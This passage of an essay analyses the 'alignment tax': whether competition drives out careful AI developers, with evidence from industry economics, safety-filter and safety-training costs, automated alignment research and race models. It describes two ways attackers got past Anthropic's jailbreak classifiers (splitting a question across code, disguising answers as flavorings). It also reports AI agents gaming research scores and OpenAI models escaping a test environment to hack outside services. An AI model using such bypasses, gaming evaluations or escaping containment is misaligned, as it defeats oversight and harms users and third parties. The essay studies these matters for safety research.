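In one example, a plant makes 100 truckloads and sells them for $1,000 each. Another makes 95 from the same inputs and sells them for $1,060 each because it always delivers on time. The second plant is 5% less productive but earns $700 more. The 5% developer could also survive this way if its customers paid about 5.3% more per answer.

Buyers will pay more for safety only if they benefit from it and can tell that they do. A builder can easily tell whether concrete arrived on time, but a company that buys a checked answer may never learn whether the check prevented anything. A competitor can also advertise checks that it doesn't carry out, so even a buyer who values safety may refuse to pay the extra 5.3%. If buyers refuse, the finding that efficiency matters more than earlier studies suggested would mean that the careful developer is more likely to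 be driven out of the market.

### Removing firms or changing them

Less efficient firms should find it harder to survive where customers can easily switch suppliers. Syverson tested this with US concrete plants, which deliver only locally because transport is expensive, and so tend to have more rivals nearby in areas with more construction. Where plants were closer together, average productivity was higher, productivity varied less between plants, and the least productive plants were more productive than their counterparts elsewhere, as one would expect if competition drove out the worst plants.

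The same pattern would appear if competition made plants improve. Backus, in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, also studied ready-mixed concrete and found no evidence that more competitive markets removed more inefficient plants or moved more business to efficient ones. His results suggest that competition raises plants' productivity directly. In an example from Syverson's review, high transport costs protected American iron mines until Brazilian ore began to compete with theirs around 1980. The productivity gains that followed came almost entirely from existing mines improving. In American retailing, by contrast, almost all the productivity growth came from national chains opening stores while less efficient single-store firms closed.

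This distinction matters a great deal for safety costs. A developer facing competition can use its machines better, as a mine can, but it can also stay in business by dropping its safety checks. Counting bankruptcies would miss that change, so low exit rates don't show that safety measures have survived.

### Investors who are right and investors who save

In the contest over the long-run future, people and institutions resemble investors more than concrete plants, because they own wealth, spend some of it and invest the rest. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) asks which investors survive as time goes on forever. Its main result is for complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible future event. In these markets, survival depends only on an investor's beliefs and patience. If everyone is equally patient, those who learn the truth take over.

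It works like repeated betting. Suppose that a coin lands heads half the time and that two investors bet on it once a year. One knows the true chance. The other thinks heads is more likely. Each saves 98% of her wealth and divides it between heads and tails in proportion to the chances she believes in. The accurate investor gains on average, but the time this takes depends enormously on the size of the other's mistake:

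| Mistaken investor's estimate for heads | Years for the accurate investor's relative wealth to double | Extra annual spending that would cancel the accurate investor's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 34 | 2% of wealth |
| 55% | 138 | 0.5% of wealth |
| 51% | about 3,500 | 0.02% of wealth |

When a mistake is one-tenth as large, competition takes about a hundred times as long to remove whoever makes it. Hongjun Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) found something similar in a more realistic model, where some investors are wrong about how fast the economy will grow. If all investors have the same preferences, those with mistaken beliefs eventually lose out, but Yan's calibrations showed that the process is "excessively slow".

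The last column of the table shows that saving can matter more than accuracy. An accurate investor loses her entire advantage over a rival who believes the probability is 60% if she spends 2% more of her wealth each year than he does. Yan found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently and substantially false beliefs dominate the market. Survival in that model depends on accuracy, patience and attitude to risk, and an investor can make up for a weakness in one with a strength in another.

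Without complete markets, being right can even lead an investor to save too little to stay in the market. In one case Blume and Easley describe, irrational optimists bid up the price of an asset. Rational investors see that it is overpriced, so they consume more now and save less. This is their best choice, but they gradually disappear from the market. Investors who think AI companies are reckless might do the same. If they sell their shares and spend the money, the optimists will own a growing part of the economy even if the optimists are wrong.

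Over a few decades, differences in how much investors save could easily hide a safety cost of 0.1% of wealth a year. Those differences would offset the cost permanently only if the careful investors kept saving more than the others for as long as the competition lasted.

### Copying what works

Fast selection wouldn't necessarily make each generation of companies more ruthless than the last. In 2007, Yudkowsky argued that companies don't evolve as organisms do, because they copy themselves too imprecisely. Genes pass almost unchanged through a huge number of generations, so small advantages can accumulate. A company may found another, but the new one has different people and habits. If each offshoot kept half its parent's advantage, only about 6% would be left after four generations. Bankruptcy would still remove bad companies, but the good ones would pass on too little of their advantage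 for later companies to build on.

Companies also copy rivals they have no connection with. Alchian called imitation the economic counterpart of heredity, and thought that some firms innovate by accident when they copy a successful rival imperfectly. But the large productivity gaps between plants show that imitation is slow or difficult. One study in Syverson's review found that plants catch up faster with the leader in their own country than with the world leader, and that plants far enough behind the world leader don't get any closer to it.

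AI weakens Yudkowsky's argument because a developer can copy a model exactly. If AI systems did most of a company's work, its owners could repeatedly copy many of its skills and habits without loss, though not its chips, licenses or reputation. A 1% advantage that would once have disappeared when a good manager retired could last indefinitely, and later improvements could build on it.

Exact copying would preserve safety measures too, but it removes much of the protection against efficient but careless competitors that Yudkowsky's argument implied. If copying were inexact, those competitors would lose some of their advantage with every copy.

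### Crises and foresight

Selection can also be slow for decades and then very fast. Some people who expect AI to weaken human control give the World Wars as an example. Industrialization had already changed which kinds of state could win a large war, but many governments reorganized only when they had to fight one. The same people point out that selection, like the damage from a growth cost, would take fewer years if AI sped up the economy.

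Crises don't always favor whoever was ahead before them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a financial disaster. A careful investor keeps 1% of her savings in assets that pay out only after the disaster, while an otherwise identical careless investor keeps none. In each year without a disaster, his wealth grows about 1% relative to hers. After 69 such years, which have a 50% chance of occurring in a row, he is twice as rich. When the disaster comes, he loses everything. An observer who looked at the market just before the disaster would probably have concluded, correctly for most of the period, that it was selecting for carelessness.

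After a disaster, a careful AI developer would benefit from its caution only if it survived and its customers remembered who caused the disaster. If an accident led governments to shut down every developer, the shutdown would punish careful and careless developers equally. A company's caution would also gain it nothing if an unaligned AI killed everyone.

Managers who can see that a cost will ruin their company may also drop it years before any crisis or bankruptcy, and AI advisers could make them better at seeing it. Competition could then change behavior everywhere while hardly any firms closed, much as it did in the iron mines.

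How far ahead managers look depends on what they care about. If a safety measure slowed a company's growth by 1%, the company would be about 1% smaller than its competitor after one and a half doublings in size. Few managers would abandon a measure their customers liked to prevent that, though an owner who cared about the next thousand years might. Competitors with enough foresight could also see that they would all be better off agreeing to accept slower growth, but proponents of the argument about foresight doubt that anyone will reach such an agreement before powerful AI arrives.

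### From concrete plants to AI companies

A cost of a few percent seldom ruins a manufacturer within a few years, which is some evidence that it wouldn't immediately ruin an AI developer. Investors who believe in an AI developer can also fund its losses for a long time, a protection that a small concrete plant may lack. As Blume and Easley point out, the fate of such a firm depends on the fate of its investors, so a careful developer could last as long as its backers had money and patience.

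In other ways, AI developers are more exposed to competition than concrete plants are. A concrete plant is safe from an efficient rival 500 miles away, but an AI company can sell to most of the world over the internet. If customers can easily switch between models, the main limit on an efficient developer's expansion may be how many chips it can get, and the cheapest developer might be able to supply nearly the whole country.

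None of these studies covers a long enough period to test the argument about small recurring costs. Collard-Wexler's data on concrete plants run from 1963 to 2000, and an economy growing by 3% a year would double only about 1.6 times in that period. A producer with a 5% growth cost would have ended up about 5% smaller than an otherwise identical competitor, a difference almost impossible to notice among plants whose productivity differs by a factor of two. After 44 doublings, the same growth cost would leave the producer 78% smaller.

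## What current safety measures cost in use, and how that cost can be lowered

AI developers don't have decades of plant records, but they can measure a safeguard's alignment tax the day they switch it on. Published taxes range from probably less than 1% of a model's compute to about half of its score on reasoning tests. One of the best-documented taxes fell by more than 95% in about a year.

### Filters against jailbreaks

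A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to give help it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field, so someone with no training in chemistry could use it at each step of making a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tried to block such prompts with two smaller models called classifiers. One checks the user's question, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off at any point. Anthropic trained both on examples that another model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

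The finished system added 23.7% to the compute for each answer. It also refused an extra 0.38% of requests on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, or about one in 260. In automated tests it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an earlier version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused far more requests. The system that added 23.7% to compute had been tested by people much less thoroughly.

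Attackers later got past this design in two ways. They scattered a forbidden question across a harmless-looking computer program and had the model reassemble it, or they had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavorings, so that it looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. In response, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

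| System | Compute (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last row applies a simple formula to numbers the main model already calculates as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. If the 2025 design still added 23.7% to the computation needed for an answer, the newest system would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the two systems protected different models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the computation of a larger model.

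Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the year before. But their version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, so the new design can explain only a small part of the drop. The gain in security is less certain than the savings. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in the newest system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but if attempts were independent, they would still have found at most one about 12% of the time.

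The filter's overhead depended on attackers as well as on engineering. Fixing the two weaknesses raised it by half, and further research then cut it by almost 98%, but a new kind of attack could raise it again.

### Losses in reasoning

Training can also make a model safer without adding compute to its answers, but those answers may be worse. In an early example from 2022, InstructGPT's training made it worse at translation and question answering. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that later methods reduced these losses but didn't quite eliminate them.

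Reasoning models have shown much larger losses. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open model that other researchers had trained to work through problems step by step. That training had raised its average score on three math and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

They then trained the model on 1,000 examples of refusals, using two different sets. In one, the model thinks briefly in a fixed form of words and refuses. In the other, it reasons at length first. The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but cut the average reasoning score to 32.5%, lower than before the model had learned to reason. The long ones left it at 56.3% but only halved the harmful answers. Two other models gave broadly similar results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

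| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After long refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% correct, 60.4% harmful | 35.4% correct, 0.8% harmful | 51.5% correct, 30.8% harmful |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6% correct, 50.7% harmful | 40.4% correct, 6.3% harmful | 54.6% correct, 42.1% harmful |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5% correct, 29.5% harmful | 34.9% correct, 1.2% harmful | 41.4% correct, 30.5% harmful |

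With long refusals, LIMO-32B lost eight points of accuracy and became no safer at all.

Training s1.1-32B on the short refusals was a one-time step that took only ten minutes on eight processors. Almost all of the alignment tax came afterward, whenever someone asked the model a hard question, so a developer that looked only at its training budget would have missed it.

These losses are not a reliable guide to those in commercial models, because Huang and colleagues used one simple recipe on three models built from the same base model, and added safety training only after the reasoning training was complete. Other researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the losses. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several, such as leaving the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training.

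*SAVeR²* (2026), a more recent attempt, first teaches a model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers whose quality a program can verify. The paper treats the safety tax as zero if the model reasons as well as it did before safety training. But a competitor could have spent the same training time improving its model's reasoning, so a developer with no measured tax might still fall behind.

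OpenAI also describes a "monitorability tax", the extra compute needed to get the same capability from a model whose reasoning is easier to monitor. Like the overhead of a filter, this tax recurs with every answer.

### An overhead measured in days

While prices are falling, a developer with a safety overhead can match a competitor's current price after a delay, which may be quite short for a 23.7% overhead. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of achieving a given score on science, math and programming tests fell by a factor of five to ten per year between April 2024 and November 2025. This estimate covers the models that offered the best performance for their price. At that pace, the delay is 34 to 48 days for a 23.7% overhead and one or two days for a 0.8% overhead.

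Other estimates of the price trend give very different lags:

| Price trend | Yearly fall | Lag from a 23.7% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, models with the highest science scores | 31-fold | 23 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues, main estimate | 5- to 10-fold | 34–48 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms alone | 3-fold | 71 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues, models with the lowest science scores | 1.7-fold | 146 days |
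| Zhu, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 152 days |

The last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which compares the posted prices of several hundred models, adjusted for capability. Gundlach and colleagues instead track the models that offer the best value and account for the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that each model needs to complete a test. Zhu's estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval that allows a lag of anywhere from three months to almost two years. Zhu's price index didn't fall from January to July 2026, and the data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task.

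The threefold fall from better algorithms may be a more useful guide to a developer's own costs than the main estimate, which partly reflects sellers accepting smaller profits. Smaller profits don't make a safety check cheaper to run, but cheaper hardware does, so the true lag is probably somewhat less than 71 days.

Converting the cost to days can also be falsely reassuring, because the competitor's costs keep falling too. If customers all switch to save a few percent, a short lag doesn't help.

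A customer's bill doesn't necessarily shrink either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer. A customer who always buys the best model therefore pays the 23.7% on a growing bill.

### Whether customers leave

If running the model accounts for half of its price, and training, staff and profit make up the rest, a 23.7% rise in compute requires a price increase of only about 12%. A developer with healthy profits could absorb the extra cost instead, at least for a while.

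Some customers say they would leave if the price rose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if it cost 25% more. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would go to a competitor and the rest would stop using AI tools, so ChatGPT would lose about a third of these subscribers. But the survey was small and the price increase was hypothetical, and people often keep paying for subscriptions they threaten to cancel.

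Software developers can switch more easily than subscribers, especially through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes their requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models that were 10% cheaper were used only 0.5–0.7% more. Customers would probably react more strongly if one model's price rose and its quality didn't, since expensive models are often better. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that use falls slightly more than 1% in the short run for each 1% rise in price. If the response were exactly proportional, an AI developer that passed on the whole 23.7% would sell about 19% less and take in the same revenue as before, while still having to pay for the classifiers.

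*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists other reasons customers stay with a model: their conversation history, the tools they have connected to it and the tests they have tuned to its behavior. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their owners can license, handled roughly 80% of OpenRouter's tokens even though they cost several times as much as open ones. But from January to July 2026, the share held by the closed models of four leading American developers fell from 62% to 23%. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

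These customers were responding to much larger price differences than a safety filter would create. The four developers were also still growing, and the number of tokens their closed models processed nearly tripled between January and July. But a developer that relies on loyal customers to cover a 23.7% overhead could lose many of them within six months. An overhead of 0.8% would be hard for customers to notice among the other differences between models.

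### Concentrating checks on dangerous actions

Checks that use a lot of compute can be practical if a developer runs them rarely. Suppose one action in every 1,000 is dangerous enough to justify 100 times the usual compute. The 1,000 actions then use as much compute as 1,099 ordinary ones (999 + 100), an overhead of about 10%. Checking every action that thoroughly would make the whole system use 100 times as much compute.

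The calculation assumes that all actions use the same amount of compute. If the dangerous one is a long project that already uses ten times as much as an average action, the overhead rises to 98%. The overhead depends on the share of compute that dangerous actions use, which may be much larger than their share of all actions.

Anthropic's newest filter works on this principle. The probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the classifier. Newer models and better engineering cut the classifier's compute to about a third, and running it on so few exchanges accounts for most of a further reduction of roughly 14 times. This only works if screening takes very little compute. In the earlier version, a small classifier screened every exchange and used about 77% of the filter's compute.

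Even a good screen produces many false alarms. The probe sends about 110 exchanges to the classifier for each one that the system finally refuses. This hardly matters when the second check is a small model. But if the second check cost 100 times as much as an ordinary answer, using it on 5.5% of the traffic would make the whole system more than six times as expensive. A developer that wants to spend that much on dangerous actions therefore needs a far more precise way to find them.

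It may be easier to organize work so that dangerous actions can happen in only a few places. Companies already restrict payments this way. Most employees can't pay from the company's bank account and have to ask somebody who can. Similarly, an AI system could write code by itself but have to ask a slower, heavily checked system to release it to customers. This fails if steps that each look harmless are dangerous in combination, as with the questions that attackers hid in pieces inside a computer program.

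Average overhead can also understate how much safety measures slow a developer down. Helping to build a more powerful successor is among the most dangerous things an AI system can do, and it is also the work that lets a developer grow. Suppose AI research uses 5% of a developer's compute and safety checks double the cost of that research. The average overhead is only 5%, but the developer gets half as much research done on the same research budget. A competitor without those checks could pull ahead even though the two companies' products cost almost the same to run.

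### Replacing running costs with research

A developer that finds a better training method may no longer need some checks on individual answers, which would replace a cost per use with a one-time cost or a cost per model. Leike expected AI systems to do much of this research, which would make it far cheaper.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published by Anthropic researchers in August, tested the idea on ten problems that have public tests, including deception, invented facts, flattery and obedience to jailbreaks. For up to 48 hours per problem, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared their results. Each trial was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to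 copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at math, college-level knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents hadn't known about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of these problems, covering seven in total. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

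The agents also cost much less than human researchers, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the processors that trained the models or the work of building the tests.

Another experiment came closer to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet received most of its alignment training. In the best of more than 50 attempts, the model trained on about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%.

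These methods add no compute to each answer, but they could still impose a recurring tax if they make the answers worse. The program rejected a method only if the loss in ability was statistically clear, so it could have accepted methods that cause small losses. It tested only three kinds of ability, and its math questions were at grade-school level. The reasoning models in *Safety Tax* lost accuracy on competition math and graduate science, and easier tests might not have revealed those losses.

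A developer may have to repeat the research for every new model. The research costs little, at around $1,000 per problem, but the time it takes might matter. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and experiments on those failures would take far longer than 30 minutes. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, and the developer would face a delay with each generation.

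Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

Honest agents could also be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a case where AI agents produce convincing research with a serious error that neither they nor the humans notice. The developer then wrongly believes its next model is aligned. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing problems with agreed tests. Many of the hardest questions in alignment have no such test, and people can't easily judge the answers. If a developer removed its running checks because of mistaken research, it would save the overhead but lose a chance to catch the mistake.

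### Choosing safety that customers want

Some safety measures pay for themselves. Before alignment training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it is nearly useless to most businesses because it rarely writes what they need. Training restricts what the model writes, and that restriction creates most of its commercial value.

Developers can also give up some abilities without losing sales. Many stories about AI catastrophe involve a system that plans for the very distant future, and no company today needs software that can plan a billion years ahead. But companies do want AI systems that can complete projects lasting weeks, and the line between useful and dangerous planning is not obvious.

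Advocates of this approach call a measure an alignment windfall if it helps align very powerful AI and also raises a company's profits within about 3 to 12 months. An example might be an AI research assistant that breaks a question into steps, because scientists can check each step before they risk their reputations on the result, and the system is easier to supervise. Companies tend to look for profitable ideas close to what they already do, so outside researchers could help by finding windfalls that companies would miss.

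Some customers clearly want trustworthy AI. Taboga writes that banks, hospitals and government agencies often care more about assurance than about capability. They want records of how a supplier handles their data and a company they can hold liable if something goes wrong. An earlier version of the Chinese model Kimi reportedly sent a user's resume to a stranger, and a developer that can rule out such mistakes can use that as a selling point.

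But competitors have every reason to adopt profitable safety measures too. Nearly every developer now trains its models to follow instructions, so doing it gives none of them an advantage. Careful developers then differ from careless ones mostly in the measures that customers won't pay for, which may include the most important ones.

Customer demand for fixes is likely to be uneven across the ten problems that Chen and colleagues studied. Customers benefit directly if a model stops inventing facts or obeying instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page. They may have mixed feelings about flattery. Most won't notice if a model stops seeking power it doesn't need.

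In 2023, it was reasonable to hope that this wouldn't matter much, because a few large and fairly cautious companies dominated the market and could tolerate some inefficiency. The rapid loss of market share on OpenRouter in 2026 makes that hope look weaker, at least for sales to software developers. Governments could still require every developer to pay for a measure, which would keep it from putting careful developers at a disadvantage. Without such a rule, a developer that wants to protect people who aren't its customers has to make the protection cheap, as Anthropic did with its filters, or find owners willing to earn less.

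## When a one-time delay is affordable

A developer can also protect strangers by waiting. It may lose customers or even a race, but the delay doesn't make later answers more expensive. According to one well-known argument, humanity could accept a delay of millions of years if that made it safer.

### Delay compared with extinction

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many lives are lost by delaying settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that computers powered by one star could do 10^42 operations per second and that simulating a human mind takes 10^17, so all the stars together could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay loses roughly 10^29 lives. His lower estimate, which counts only biological people and allows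 for 10 billion around each star, is still more than 10 trillion lives per second.

Bostrom argues against hurrying, because whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. He claims that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but it works if the stars stay usable for a billion years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. On the same assumption, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one in a billion. Paul Christiano similarly points out that decades are small beside astronomical timescales.

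According to the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use Bostrom's title to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, whereas he meant the loss from expanding late. The entry suggests calling the loss from never expanding "astronomical stakes" instead.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on caring about people who don't exist yet. He also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who are alive now or will come to exist anyway. She wants present people to live long enough to enjoy the new technology, so she has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. About 0.8% of people die each year. If the technology would save everyone still alive when it arrived, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a ten-year delay by about eight. A one-year delay could easily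 meet that standard if the risk is as high as many AI researchers fear, but a century's delay could not.

### The premise that nobody else is racing

In *Astronomical Waste*, all of humanity waits together, and the stars are still there when it arrives. It loses only the fuel they burned in the meantime. The argument therefore assumes that nobody else takes the resources first. Bostrom comes close to admitting this in a footnote, where he says that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that another civilization won't get to parts of it before us. A careful AI developer that waits faces the same risk from a rival company a few miles away.

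Competition can completely change the result. Suppose that two developers each expect to end up with half of all resources. One of them can wait two years, which would lower the chance of losing control of its AI from 40% to 10%. If it loses control, it loses its own share and nothing else. Without the delay, it can expect 60% of a half, or 30% of all resources. With the delay, its prospects depend on how fast its competitor grows:

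| Competitor's doubling time | Careful developer's share if it keeps control | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 48% | 43% |
| 5 years | 43% | 39% |
| 2 years | 33% | 30% |
| 1 year | 20% | 18% |

The delay makes the developer's AI safer by 30 percentage points. If the competitor's resources double every year, that gain doesn't justify a two-year delay, though by Bostrom's reckoning it would justify waiting 300 million years. With these numbers, the developer should wait only if the delay is shorter than the time the competitor's resources take to double.

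The table assumes the developer cares only about its own share. If the competitor's owners want much the same things and can control their AI, the developer loses little by falling behind. If they can't control it and the result would kill everyone, the careful developer gains nothing by making its own AI safe two years later. It would do better to spend its time persuading the competitor to wait.

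### How large a one-time loss can be

Christiano and Wei Dai disagreed about a different one-time disadvantage: people care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. Christiano suggested considering only people's preferences about the long term. People who care little about it then make up a smaller part of the total. He accepted that this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage but said it "doesn't change the basic dynamics of strategy-stealing". Dai called this too glib. He thought people might, on reflection, wish they had given the long term much more weight. In that case, even a one-time advantage for unaligned AI could lose them much of the universe's potential value.

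Christiano and Dai can both be right, because Christiano is talking about whether the loss keeps growing and Dai about how large it is. Suppose that humans own 99 units of resources and an unaligned AI owns one, which it invests in full. If the humans invest a tenth of their resources for the long run and spend the rest, they have 9.9 units invested, or 91% of the total invested. If they invest only a hundredth, they have 0.99 units and the AI has slightly more than half of the total. If everyone's investments then grow at the same rate, the shares never change, but in the second case the humans have already lost about half of the future.

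Christiano replied that he was worried about this too, especially about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Giving resources to the AI does more damage than dropping out of the competition. In the first case above, the humans spend 89.1 units on themselves. If they gave a tenth of that to the AI instead, it would have as much invested as they do, and their share would fall from 91% to 50%.

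Losing half of all resources is worse for some actors than for others. Bostrom mentions that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with much less money. An actor that only wants ten billion people to live comfortably could do that with a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, so it could accept a very long delay as long as others left it that much. An actor that wants as many happy lives as possible would lose half of what it cares about. Bostrom's utilitarian is this second kind of actor, so she has the most to lose from a delay that lets someone else get ahead, even though she can best tolerate a delay that everyone shares.

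### When a hundred days decide the outcome

In Kokotajlo's fast-takeoff scenario, an AI system that reaches a certain level of performance starts to improve extremely quickly while its costs collapse. This happens inside one laboratory and gives whoever controls the system a decisive advantage over everyone else. In his example, a second project loses because it takes 100 days longer, even though its system is twice as capable and half the price.

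Economic growth alone would have to be extremely fast to cause this. With steady exponential growth, a project that starts 100 days late ends up with less than 1% of the two projects' combined resources only if both projects' resources double about every 15 days or faster. But a leader may not need to outgrow its rival if it can sabotage the rival's computers or persuade a government to shut the rival down.

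Recurring costs matter much less in a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo thinks an expensive alignment method would be only a minor problem for the leading project, because the project could attract enormous investment, for example by being nationalized, and pay the extra cost without selling anything. A developer that expects a fast takeoff therefore has reason to prefer a method that is ready now but doubles its running costs over a cheap one that needs another four months.

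In a later comment, Kokotajlo questioned his definition of the date that matters. He had defined it as the date when a system can be built, but a responsible project might choose not to build a system it could build. If there are only a few major projects and they are all fairly careful, the earliest design has an advantage but won't necessarily win. He also suggested hoping for a contest in which dates matter moderately, because a very long contest gives competitors time to eliminate whatever people value and a very short one doesn't leave enough time for alignment.

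### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a team will give up to finish first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, it causes a disaster. Safety is a one-time tax in this model because it slows a team down only before the finish.

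A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values another team's success depends on what the paper calls enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and enmity is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which lowers its score to 1.2. The other team can't beat that even if it takes no precautions. If the leader were any safer, the other team could overtake it and would have nothing to lose by trying. So the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, and there is a 70% chance of disaster.

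If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the other team would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, so winning would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth the same, because the leader has a 60% chance of succeeding and the other team values that success at 0.5. The other team therefore has no reason to catch up, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader has the same lead as before, but it can choose twice as much safety because its rival minds losing less.

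The model also covers teams that know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all n teams choose the same safety level s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount x. If m is the maximum capability and e is enmity, its chance of winning rises by x/m, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

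s = m/(e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. With a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
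| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a smaller lead. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can't win unless all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams are added. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

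Information is dangerous for a similar reason. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. AI companies now publish test scores with almost every release, so they have a good idea of who is ahead, though they still don't know how far they have to go. The last column is therefore probably the closest to their situation.

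The model has a single finish line, and a team gives up the same amount of speed for each unit of safety, no matter how safe it already is. In practice, the first two weeks of security work may prevent far more accidents than the next two. A leader could then be quite safe even with a small lead. The paper also says that teams could agree to take more precautions than the equilibrium allows, and that trusting one another or merging would help.

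Anthropic appears to have reasoned similarly about its own lead. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became more capable than the company could control, but rolled back that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

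### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had paused some of their training anyway. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for achieving certain results. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring.

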